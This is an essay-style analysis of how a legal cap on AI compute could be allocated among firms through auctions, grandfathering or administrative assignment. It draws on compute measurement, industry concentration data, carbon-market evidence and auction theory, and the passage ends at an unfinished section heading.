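# Auctions, grandfathering and administrative assignment of capped AI compute

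## Compute caps and the question of who gets the compute

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computing power that AI developers and other covered users may use in a given period. When a cap binds, firms want more compute than the law permits, so an authority has to decide who gets it. It could auction the rights to use compute, give them free to existing users in proportion to their past use (grandfathering), let officials choose among applicants (administrative assignment), or distribute them equally or by lottery.

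Auctions seem to favor rich firms, grandfathering seems to favor incumbents, and administrative assignment seems to favor whoever knows the officials. No government or treaty body has yet allocated AI compute under a general cap, so nobody can check these suspicions directly. The evidence has to come from economic theory, laboratory experiments, and fields where governments have already rationed something scarce, such as radio spectrum, the right to emit carbon dioxide or, partly, AI chips.

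### How to count compute

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and the easiest for governments to control. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a regulator can withhold them. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies control the key steps in making the chips. Most important for a cap, compute can be measured and allotted in units, which algorithms cannot.

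The most basic unit of compute is the operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. At that speed, one H100 performs about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. On 16-bit numbers, which carry more precision, the rated speed is about half that, at 989 trillion. Real jobs run slower than the rated speeds because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A rule that counts operations therefore has to specify the kind of operation, and someone has to determine how many each job actually performed.

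Chip-hours are easier to log. One chip in use for one hour is one chip-hour, whatever the chip was doing. But an hour on a new chip may be worth several on an old one. The third way of counting accounts for this by converting everything into hours or numbers of a standard chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses the H100 as the standard. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

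Without conversion weights, a firm could increase its compute under a cap by switching to more powerful chips. If the law allowed a firm 10,000 chips, it could replace its H100s with TPUv7s and legally have 2.3 times the compute. This would happen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. The compute in those shipments grew faster than the number of chips, doubling over the same period, because the newer chips were more powerful.

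Peak speed is a crude weight, though. Running a finished model for its users (inference) depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips pass data to one another, and two chips with the same peak speed can differ a good deal on both. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for these differences. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reported that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The average 8-bit operation therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start, and a cap written in 8-bit operations would have missed that gain.

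Whoever writes the conversion table is already distributing compute. If the table understates the performance of one maker's chips, firms that run on those chips get extra compute for every unit of rights they hold. When the authority corrects the mistake, those firms need more rights to run the same machines. They would very likely lobby over the table.

### Four rules that people call caps

People use the word "cap" for several different rules, and most of them raise no question of who gets what.

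Some rules set a threshold that triggers duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but a provider that meets them may cross the threshold any number of times. A limit on the size of a single training run is stricter because it forbids the largest runs, but it doesn't limit the number of smaller ones, so a firm and its rival could each do twenty runs just under the limit. Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" in roughly this sense, for physical limits on the networking between chips that would make it hard to connect enough of them for a very large run.

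Other proposals limit the share of a firm's compute that it can spend on research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a 10% limit as an example. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% limit on research into new capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway in which AI systems speed up AI research) by a year. Under that limit, a firm with 60 units of compute could use 9 for this research. If it bought another 60, it could use 18, and no other firm would have to give anything up.

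A cap on total compute is different because any compute one firm uses is unavailable to others. If the law permits 100 units and one firm uses 60, only 40 remain. The authority therefore has to choose who gets the compute. Even "first come, first served" is a choice, and it favours firms with machines already running.

Proposals for limits have multiplied during 2026, mostly from people who think AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone can make them safe. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capability improvements "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". By late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberate pacing (Lifland, Halstead et al., *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).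 In Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

The essay and the letter ask for slower progress, and a cap on total compute is only one way to get it. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms get more from the same hardware, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time, and that some dangerous models may need little compute. They also warn that controls on compute can concentrate power. That risk depends a good deal on who receives the compute.

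### What an allowance permits

An allowance is the right to use one unit of compute under the cap. Before an authority chooses how to distribute allowances, it has to decide what kind of right an allowance is. It could resemble a piece of land or a parking permit, and firms would bid, lobby and plan very differently for the two.

If allowances lasted only a year, a firm would have to commit to building a data centre without knowing whether it could legally switch the machines on. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an American data centre takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips, and its financial model then gives the site a working life of twelve years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. An owner without allowances would also forgo revenue every month. *The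 Compute Coalition* estimates this revenue at nearly $200 million a month for a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips when it starts running at full capacity.

Long allowances remove this risk but can lock in an outdated distribution of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise. Ten-year allowances based on use in 2023 would have fixed the shares of an industry that has since changed greatly. One compromise is to stagger the terms so that part of the total comes up for redistribution each year. Builders would still carry some risk, but newcomers could apply for that part.

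The authority also has to decide whether firms may save unused allowances. If allowances lapse at the end of the year, firms will use up what they have left on low-value work in December. If firms can keep them, compute use becomes smoother in ordinary times, but stockpiles build up. Suppose a lab receives 40 units a year under a total annual cap of 100 and saves half of them for four years. In the fifth year it has 80 saved units and 40 new ones, so it can lawfully use 120, more than the entire cap. This might not matter much for a pollutant that accumulates slowly, but it matters a lot for a cap meant to hold back very large training runs, and an authority would probably want to limit how much a firm may carry forward.

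Resale allows an allowance to move from a firm with little use for it to one that would use it better. It also gives firms a reason to apply for free allowances they don't plan to use, since they can sell them. If the authority forbids resale, its initial allocation is final. It may still have good reason to forbid resale, or at least to vet buyers, because a government that has inspected one lab's security may not want that lab's compute to pass to a firm it has never inspected.

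An authority that can cancel allowances can tighten the cap when a new danger appears and punish firms that cheat. But lenders will not lend much against an allowance that may be cancelled, and a firm that depends on officials' goodwill has a strong reason to seek their favour, however it got its allowance. A rule that let the authority cancel allowances only for proven breaches, and tighten the cap only by cutting all allowances by the same percentage, would keep most of the flexibility and leave less room for favouritism.

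Scope is probably the hardest of these choices. Firms use compute both to develop AI systems and to run them for users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap that covered only final training runs would thus have applied to less than half of the firm's compute. Lifland gives a reason to cover experiments too. If regulators hold back only the big runs, researchers will keep finding better methods, and the unused improvements will accumulate until a run is approved, when they may all arrive at once.

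A cap on development alone needs a boundary between development and deployment that auditors can defend. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because a model produces many answers and then learns from their scores. Producing the answers is inference at the hardware level, but its purpose is training. Larsen and Dean would classify such work by what it contributes to, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. If deployment needed no allowances, every firm would have a motive to describe its work as deployment. A cap on both avoids this problem, but it makes a hospital's chatbot draw on the same limited supply as a frontier training run. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale compute out of any controls, which would spare many minor users, though probably not the company that serves the hospital's chatbot from a large data centre. Whatever the cap covers, the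 authority needs an inventory of compute. Lifland points out that auditors must verify the uses they can see and also establish that no hidden compute exists.

### Who has the compute now

A cap would apply to an industry where compute is already very concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself.

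Ownership and use are different things, however, and the leading labs look smaller when measured by use. These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
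| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide, and the order of the top two could easily be reversed. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Customers had bought some 20 million by then, of which Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million were running, so the five labs used somewhat less than two-fifths of the compute in operation. Other uses include selecting advertisements and recommending content, which take a significant amount of compute at Google and Meta, and the wide range of work done by customers who rent from cloud companies. Under a cap on all AI compute, the labs would compete with those uses, several of which are very profitable.

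Because some AI labs use chips they don't own, regulators must also decide whether allowances should go to owners or users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. If allowances go to owners, these two labs receive almost none directly and depend on their cloud providers, some of which run competing labs. If allowances go to users, the providers can rent out their chips only to customers who have allowances. Either rule is workable, but they would enrich different firms.

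An international cap would first have to be divided among countries. About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Governments with such unequal shares are unlikely to agree that present use is the fair starting point.

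Spending on compute is at least as uneven as ownership. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the year's spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for the same month reported that the largest cloud owners were on course for $770 billion of capital spending. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion on compute for 2026, roughly triple its budget for the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate close to $40 billion, against $433 million in all of 2023. These sums overlap, because Anthropic's spending includes rent to Amazon and Google for data centres they paid to build. But the difference in scale is real, and it is why people expect the conglomerates to win an auction. Their money is also limited, as Epoch AI found that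 the five big owners' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

### Five firms and 100 units

The methods are easier to compare with a hypothetical example, in which five firms together use 200 units of compute a year and the government caps the total at 100.

| Firm | Present use (units) | Most it could use (units) | Value per unit ($ million) | Cash ($ million) |
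|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a wealthy conglomerate | 100 | 100 | 4 | ample |
| B, a leading lab | 60 | 60 | 6 | 80 |
| C, a smaller lab | 30 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| D, a start-up | 10 | 30 | 9 | 20 |
| E, a well-connected newcomer | 0 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

Value per unit is what the firm would earn by using one unit for the year, after paying for chips and electricity but before paying for the allowance. For simplicity, each firm's value is the same for every unit.

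The 100 units earn the most if they go first to the firms that earn the most per unit. D takes 30 units and earns 30 × 9 = $270 million, B takes 60 and earns 60 × 6 = $360 million, and C takes the last 10 and earns $50 million. A and E get nothing, and the total is $680 million. The lowest total from using all 100 units is $360 million, with E earning $40 million from 20 units and A earning $320 million from 80. Before the cap, the four active firms earned $1,000 million from their 200 units. The cap therefore costs the industry at least $320 million a year, and a bad allocation can double that loss to $640 million.

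The best allocation is very different from present use. A, which uses half of all compute today, would get none, and D would triple its use even though the rule is meant to restrict every firm. The best allocation also doesn't match what firms can afford. B's 60 units are worth $360 million to it, but it has $80 million in cash, while D has $20 million and its units are worth $270 million. A can afford as much compute as it wants, but it earns less from each unit than any firm except E.

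The figure of 680 measures what firms can earn, which may be a poor guide to what the public gains. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous behaviour might place a low value on a unit of compute because nobody pays for the results, while a firm with a lucrative but risky product might place a high value on it. An authority that cares about public benefit could reasonably prefer an allocation with a smaller total, but it would then need another way to distinguish useful applicants from those who are only persuasive.

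## When the first allocation matters

If firms can resell allowances, a bad first allocation may not last, because both sides gain when an allowance moves to a firm that earns more from it. In economists' strong version of this argument, the first allocation affects who ends up richer but not who uses the resource. If that were true of compute, the choice between auctions, grandfathering and administrative assignment would mostly be about who gets the money.

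### Why resale could correct any first allocation

The argument goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which discusses a rancher whose cattle stray and trample a neighbour's crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher $50 and destroy $30 worth of corn. If the farmer has the right to keep cattle out, the rancher will offer between $30 and $50 for permission, and the farmer will accept. If the rancher has the right to let cattle roam, the farmer will pay at most $30 to stop the extra steer, and the rancher will refuse. The steer grazes either way, and the initial right affects only whether the rancher pays the farmer. This result assumes that bargaining costs nothing, and much of the article examines what happens when bargaining is costly.

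David Montgomery carried the idea over to markets with many firms in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972). Montgomery proved that, under perfect competition, trade in pollution licences leads firms to the cheapest way of meeting a limit, however the authority first distributed the licences. The core of the reasoning is short. Suppose a firm receives *a* allowances, uses *x* of them, and earns *v(x)* from doing so. It buys or sells the difference at the market price *p*. Its profit is

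*v(x) − p(x − a) = [v(x) − px] + pa*

The firm chooses *x*, but *a* appears only in the last term, which is a fixed sum of money. The firm will therefore use the same amount of compute whether it received a thousand free allowances or none. Using a free allowance still has an opportunity cost, which is the price the firm could have sold it for.

Hahn and Stavins, in *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, called this result the "independence property". A trading system has the property if firms meet the cap at the lowest cost and the final pattern of use doesn't depend on the first allocation. This would appeal to a legislature, which could hand out allowances to win votes without making the cap more expensive to meet.

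The argument holds only if the law allows resale and trading is cheap. Otherwise, firms will hold on to allowances that others value more. Each firm also has to be too small to move the price. A firm that starts with many allowances gains from a high price, so if it can raise the price by holding some back, *a* affects its decisions. Finally, buyers need enough money. If a firm has only *m* in cash, *p(x − a)* can't exceed *m*, so a firm that starts with few allowances may never reach the *x* it wants.

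### Resale among the five firms

The five firms from the earlier example show how much the cash condition matters. The worst allocation of the 100 units gave 80 to A, the conglomerate, and 20 to E, the well-connected newcomer. If A and E used these units themselves, the total would be $360 million, compared with a best possible $680 million.

Suppose the firms can now trade and none is short of cash. The price settles at $5 million a unit. At a higher price, only D (the start-up) and B (the leading lab) would buy, and they can use only 90 of the 100 units. At a slightly lower price, C (the smaller lab) would want all 30 units it could use, and demand would reach 120. At $5 million, A sells all its units because it earns only $4 million from using each one, and E sells too. D ends up with 30 units, B with 60 and C with 10, which is the best allocation. If the authority had instead given all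 100 units to D, D would have kept 30 and sold 70, and the final allocation would have been the same.

| Firm | Units used after resale | Gain if A and E start with everything ($ million) | Gain if D starts with everything ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 120 | 620 |
| E | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 680 | 680 |

Any starting allocation leads to the same pattern of use, because each firm compares its own value for a unit with the same price of $5 million. D is $500 million richer in one case than in the other, which is the market value of the 100 units.

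With the stated cash limits, resale corrects only part of the bad allocation. B has $80 million, C has $40 million and D has $20 million, and suppose that nobody can borrow. If A and E start with all the units, the price can't fall below $4 million a unit, because A would rather use units than sell them for less. At that price, B can buy only 20 units, C 10 and D 5. A uses the other 65, and the total value is $475 million. Resale recovers $115 million of the $320 million that the bad allocation lost.

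If D starts with everything, it again keeps 30 units and sells 70. But B and C can afford only 30 of those between them, so A buys 40, and the total is $600 million. If the authority initially gives D 30 units, B 60 and C 10, nobody needs to trade and the total is $680 million. The same firms in the same market now produce three different results, depending only on who started with the allowances.

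### Power plants that lost their free allowances

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), the carbon market that opened in 2005, provided a natural test. Until 2012 power producers received free allowances, each a right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. From 2013 most had to buy theirs. Ten countries qualified for an exemption, either because their grids were poorly connected to the rest of Europe or because they were relatively poor and relied heavily on one fossil fuel. Eight used it to keep giving their producers free allowances in exchange for investment in modernisation.

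*Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) compared the two groups. If the independence property holds, losing free allowances should make a firm buy more allowances but shouldn't change how much it emits. An earlier presentation of the study (Zaklan, 2021) used data from 2009 to 2017 on 304 coal and gas producers that lost their free allowances and 81 in the exempt countries. Zaklan measured how much emissions changed in each group after 2012 and took the difference, so that shocks common to both groups would roughly cancel out.

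In the full sample, the firms that lost their allowances cut emissions by about 10 to 14% relative to the others. But the groups were not much alike, since the median firm in the exempt countries emitted about 683,000 tonnes a year, compared with 191,000 elsewhere. When Zaklan matched firms that had similar emissions before the change, the estimated cut shrank to 6 to 8% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger producers replaced the lost allowances by buying more, on average some 500,000 to 800,000 a year per firm.

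Small producers seemed to behave differently. The quarter of firms with the lowest emissions cut them by about 19% after losing their allowances, and they didn't buy noticeably more allowances. Zaklan suggests that this could be due to trading costs, which the literature estimates at about €0.50 to €1.50 per allowance, or that small firms may attend more closely to emissions when they run short of allowances. These firms produced less than 1% of the sector's emissions, so their cuts barely changed the total.

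This is fairly encouraging for the independence property, but the estimate is imprecise. With the most demanding controls, it was a 5.6% cut with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a cut of about 17% to a rise of about 8%. Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reran the analysis and found no errors in the code. They agree that the data don't reject independence for the sector or for large emitters, but stop short of concluding that it holds. When they allowed for policies and shocks shared by firms in the same country, the uncertainty in the full sample nearly doubled. The result for small firms mostly disappeared when they moved the line between small and large. With a single cut-off for both groups of countries, its sign reversed, although that estimate was also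 insignificant.

Only about a fifth of the firms that had supposedly lost their free allowances received none from 2013 to 2017, because producers could still get some for heating or cooling. When Coiffard and colleagues reclassified firms by the allowances they actually received, those with few free allowances tended to emit more than the others. The researchers couldn't explain this. Part of it may be mechanical, because when a firm's emissions rise, any given number of free allowances covers a smaller share of them. But that doesn't explain why they found a similar pattern when they sorted firms by how much their free allocation had fallen.

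Evidence from other industries is less favourable. *From Free to Fee* (Alder, Franzmeyer and Hattemer, 2025) covers several sectors and concludes that selling allowances reduces emissions. Köveker and Sogalla found that German manufacturers emitted less per unit of output after their free allocations shrank. Marchioro's *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics* finds that French plants with tighter allocations cut emissions more than their peers, partly because some plants closed. These studies don't all contradict the theory, since it concerns allowances that a firm gets whatever it does next. A manufacturer in the EU ETS can lose its free allowances by closing a plant, so the allowances also subsidise keeping plants open.

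The power sector is probably close to the best case for independence, because allowances were uniform, the market was large, and firms had little reason to care which other firm bought their allowances. Even there, the evidence is consistent with a moderate effect of the first allocation.

### Auctions and grandfathering in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can control who first receives allowances and know in advance who ought to end up with them. *An experimental study of auctions versus grandfathering to assign pollution permits* (Goeree, Palmer, Holt and colleagues, 2010) compared the two methods in this setting, with participants able to trade afterwards. The study grew out of a dispute over the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States. Industry representatives warned in 2006 that electricity prices would rise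 if firms had to pay for allowances. Economists replied that firms would charge customers for the value of allowances even if they received them free, but officials apparently found this hard to believe.

*Auctions with Consignment Sales of Free Allocations of Resource Rights and Permits* (Holt, 2016) describes an experiment in which twelve people took part in each market and earned real money. Six ran dirty firms, which needed two allowances per unit of product and had other costs of $4 to $8 per unit. The other six ran clean firms, which needed one allowance per unit and had other costs of $8 to $12. Under grandfathering, the dirty firms received 12 of the 18 allowances in each of the nine rounds, and the clean firms received 6. In the auction version, all 18 were for sale, and every winner paid the highest losing bid. Participants could then trade allowances in a spot market before selling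 their product, and they could save unused allowances for later.

Theory predicts a price of $8 per allowance under both methods. At that price a dirty firm's costs rise by $16 a unit and a clean firm's by $8, so most production should move to the clean firms. The predicted product price is $21, at which customers buy 15 units. To make 15 units with exactly 18 allowances, the clean firms have to make 12 and the dirty firms 3. The clean firms should therefore end up with 12 allowances and the dirty firms with 6, the reverse of the grandfathered allocation.

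Under grandfathering, resale didn't correct the initial allocation. The dirty firms withheld allowances from the spot market, allowance prices rose above the predicted level, and holdings stayed skewed towards the firms that had received the most. In the auction, the clean firms won most of the allowances immediately, so there was less need to trade. The results gave more support to the economists' claim about product prices. Participants with free allowances passed on their full market value to customers, and product prices were only slightly lower with auctions. The initial allocation did, however, have a large effect on which firms produced.

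Another experiment, reported in *Investment Incentives under Emission Trading* (Camacho-Cuena, Requate and Waichman, 2012), found auctioning and grandfathering equivalent, as theory predicts, although the rules of the resale market affected how efficiently people traded. So resale doesn't always fail as it did in the Goeree experiment. That failure may be due in large part to the experiment's design, in which the firms with the most allowances were also the ones that needed to sell, which is similar to giving most of the compute to A.

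The participants in these studies had no stake in a real allowance market, but experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. For *Emissions Trading with Consignment Auctions*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2022) recruited hundreds of Chinese power-plant managers during training for their country's carbon market. Each market had 20 firms and ran for three simulated years. In one version, firms received free allowances and could trade them. In two others, the organisers took back 10% of the allowances each year and auctioned them before trading began. Fewer firms ended the year short of allowances in the versions with auctions, because there was less hoarding and less reckless selling.

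California requires something similar on a larger scale. According to Holt, regulated utilities there must put all their free allowances into the auction. They get a proportional share of the revenue and buy back what they need. In the first two sessions of a follow-up experiment, such a rule brought auction prices close to the predicted level and shifted more production to the clean firms. Two sessions are very little evidence, but the rule is promising as a way to compensate incumbents without letting them hoard allowances.

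### How far the argument carries over to compute

A ban on resale would, on paper, make the first allocation final. In the example, A and E would keep their units and the total would stay at $360 million. A government might accept that loss for the sake of security, but it would have trouble preventing firms from getting around the ban. If data centre owners hold the allowances, they can rent out their machines, which lets other firms use the compute without any transfer of allowances. A firm could also buy the company that holds the allowances. Vetting buyers would be less restrictive than a ban, but it would still reduce the number of bidders for each unit.

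Trading costs look like the smallest problem, because a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute can afford lawyers and brokers. The costs would fall mainly on small users such as university groups, much as they may have fallen on small power producers in Europe. They will be higher if the authority has to inspect each transfer or convert between types of chip.

The small number of large users is a more serious concern. Zaklan studied 385 firms, while just five own most of the world's AI compute. Suppose that A starts with all 100 units and the other firms have plenty of cash. If A has to charge everyone the same price, it does best at just under $6 million a unit, where it sells 90 units and uses 10 itself. C gets nothing, and the total value is $670 million instead of $680 million. A gains nearly $80 million compared with selling at the competitive price, at the buyers'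 expense. The waste was worse in the Goeree experiment, so the $10 million loss here is only weak evidence that market power wastes little compute.

A large holder may do more damage if its customers are also its competitors. Holt notes that firms resist selling spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry mobile calls and data, to their competitors. A seller of compute allowances would likewise count the business it would lose to a stronger rival (the foreclosure value of keeping the allowance). If A expected to lose $3 million for each unit that B used, it would want at least $7 million a unit. B can't pay more than $6 million without losing money, so the sale wouldn't happen, even though B earns more from compute than A does.

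Google and Microsoft already rent computing power to labs that compete with their own, which is good evidence that rivals can trade. But today a cloud company can build another data centre for its own researchers. Under a binding cap, any computing power it rented to a rival would leave less for its own use, so I expect it would charge rivals more. An authority that relied on resale would be assuming that this increase is small.

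Cash is probably the condition most likely to fail for smaller firms. D may struggle to borrow $4 million for a unit that would earn it $9 million, because a lender can't easily tell D from a start-up that merely claims it can earn that much, and an allowance that the government may cancel is poor collateral. The large labs can raise money more easily, since investors already finance spending far beyond their revenue.

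Cash shortages can fade. Suppose A and E receive the same 80 and 20 units every year, the price stays at $4 million for the first three years, and D spends everything it earns on allowances. D buys 5 units in the first year and earns $45 million. That pays for 11 units in the second year and 25 in the third, and by the fourth year D can afford all 30. B grows from 20 units to 45 by the third year and can afford more than 50 in the fourth, even though the price has begun to rise. Resale would then come close to the best allocation, but with a three-year delay.

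For carbon dioxide, a three-year delay would cost money but do little to change which firms are worth supplying. In AI it might change this, because a lab can use this year's compute to build models that attract customers and help with next year's research. Rivals would gain some of that advantage through published work and departing staff, so its size is uncertain. Suppose the firm that uses the most compute in a year earns 25% more from each unit from then on. With the cash limits, A uses the most in the first two years, and its value per unit rises from $4 million to $5 million and then to $6.25 million. It can then outbid B, whose units are still worth $6 million each. Without the cash limits, B would have used the most compute in the first year, and its value per unit would have risen to $7.5 million while A's stayed at $4 million.

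## How an auction of compute allowances would work

An auction gives compute to the firms that bid the most for it. If those firms also earn the most from it, the initial allocation is right and resale isn't needed to correct it. How close an auction comes to this depends a good deal on its rules and on who bids. European governments that sold very similar mobile-phone licences in 2000 raised between €20 and €650 per inhabitant (Klemperer 2002, *How (Not) to Run Auctions*).

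### Sealed bids at a single price

The EU sells carbon allowances in a single round of sealed bids, and a government could sell compute allowances in nearly the same way. EEX, the exchange that runs the sales, sets out the rules in *Auction Design*. A bidder states how many allowances it wants, in multiples of 500, and the most it will pay for each. It can enter several bids at different prices, and it can't see anyone else's. When bidding closes, the exchange sorts the bids from the highest price to the lowest and adds up the quantities until they reach the number of allowances for sale. The bid that reaches this number sets the clearing price. Everyone who bid a higher price gets what they asked for and pays the clearing price instead of their own bid. If several bids tie at the clearing price, a random draw decides their order.

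Suppose the five firms cannot borrow and bid honestly for the 100 units in such an auction. Each firm bids for as many units as it can use and afford, at any price up to what a unit is worth to it.

| Price per unit ($ million) | A | B | C | D | E | Total units wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| 4 | up to 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | up to 135 |

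At $5 million a unit, the firms want only 28 units. At $4 million, A (the conglomerate) will take as many as it can get, so the auction clears at that price. B, the leading lab, gets 20 units, C gets 10 and D, the start-up, gets 5, provided they bid slightly above $4 million to avoid the random draw. A gets the other 65. E values a unit at only $2 million and gets nothing. The government collects $400 million, and the total value is $475 million.

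Resale led to this same pattern of use when A and E started with all the units, but with the auction the public gets the money. The auction still falls $205 million short of the best total because of the cash limits, not the format. Without those limits, it would clear at $5 million and produce the best allocation.

The EU chose this format to keep the auctions fair and cheap to run and to make them harder to manipulate, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2830* (2023). The random draw makes collusion harder because firms that secretly agree on a price can't be sure which of them will win at that price. Under the regulation, each auction also has a minimum price, based on what traders are paying for allowances while bidding is open, and is cancelled if bids don't reach it.

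A compute authority could copy nearly all of this except the minimum price, because there would be no allowance trades to base it on before the first sale. The EU has the same problem with its new carbon market for buildings and road transport, and its rules let the first auctions there go ahead without a minimum. A compute authority could instead set a rough minimum using chip rental prices. The right to run a standard chip for an hour would be worth about the hourly rental price minus the cost of providing that hour. A binding cap would raise rents, so a minimum based on rents before the cap would probably be too low, but it would still prevent allowances from selling at very low prices.

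### Bidding for units that differ

Sealed bids at a single price work well when every unit is the same, but radio licences differ. A licence for New York is worth more than one for Wyoming, and some firms want the New York licence mainly if they can also get New Jersey's. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore adopted a different format, the simultaneous ascending auction, in 1994.

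All the licences are on sale at once, and bidding proceeds in rounds. In each round, a firm can raise the highest bid on any licence. Bidding on every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bid on any of them, so a firm that loses one licence can still switch to another. Each firm pays a deposit beforehand that limits how many people its licences may cover. If the firm bids on too little, its limit falls, which stops firms from waiting until the end to bid.

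Compute allowances would also differ from one another if the law tied them to places, perhaps because each region's electricity grid can support only so many chips. For example, the authority might sell one block of allowances for use in Virginia and one for use in Texas, and let each lab win only one.

| | Value of the Virginia block ($ million) | Value of the Texas block ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
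| Lab 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Lab 2 | 90 | 85 |
| Lab 3 | 60 | 60 |

In each round, a lab bids on the block that would earn it more profit at current prices. Labs 1 and 2 both start with Virginia, while Lab 3 bids on whichever block is cheaper. Once Virginia costs $5 million more than Texas, Lab 2 would profit as much from Texas, so it switches. Lab 3 drops out when both blocks cost more than $60 million. Lab 1 gets Virginia for about $65 million, and Lab 2 gets Texas for about $60 million.

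Binmore and Klemperer (2002), in *The Biggest Auction Ever*, give a short proof that such an auction puts each licence in the right hands. Call the final prices *p* for Virginia and *q* for Texas, and let *v* and *t* be a lab's values for the two blocks. At the end, each winner prefers its own block to the other one at those prices:

*v₁ − p ≥ t₁ − q* and *t₂ − q ≥ v₂ − p*

If we add the two inequalities, the prices cancel and leave *v₁ + t₂ ≥ t₁ + v₂*. Here, 100 + 85 is at least 80 + 90, so swapping the blocks can't raise the total. Giving a block to a losing bidder can't raise it either, because the losers stopped bidding when the prices passed their values. The proof assumes that bidders know their own values, have enough cash, and don't hold back to influence the price.

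It also assumes that each firm wants one block. If a training run needs both, a lab has to bid on each without knowing whether it will win the other, and may pay for only half of what it needs. Package bidding removes this risk by letting firms bid for a group of licences as a whole, according to Penn State's archive of FCC auction data. But the number of possible packages grows very quickly with the number of licences, which makes the auction harder for both the bidders and the auctioneer.

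Paul Milgrom, who won a Nobel prize for work on auctions and helped design the FCC's format, has been working on package bidding for compute. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes an exchange planned by Milgrom's company Auctionomics and the trading firm OneChronos. A customer might want Nvidia's B200 chips but accept more hours on older H100s at a lower price. Another might need an uninterrupted week, while a third could stop whenever someone else had an urgent job. The exchange would take such bids from many buyers and sellers and find the best match. In September 2025 the companies hinted that it would launch soon.

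That exchange would have no cap, so suppliers could build more data centres when the price of compute rose. Under a binding cap, a higher price only changes who gets the compute. The technology might still be useful for resale, and the prices of different chips would help an authority check its conversion table. But if the table works and allowances are not tied to locations, allowances are interchangeable and the sealed-bid format is simpler.

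### Why large bidders ask for less than they want

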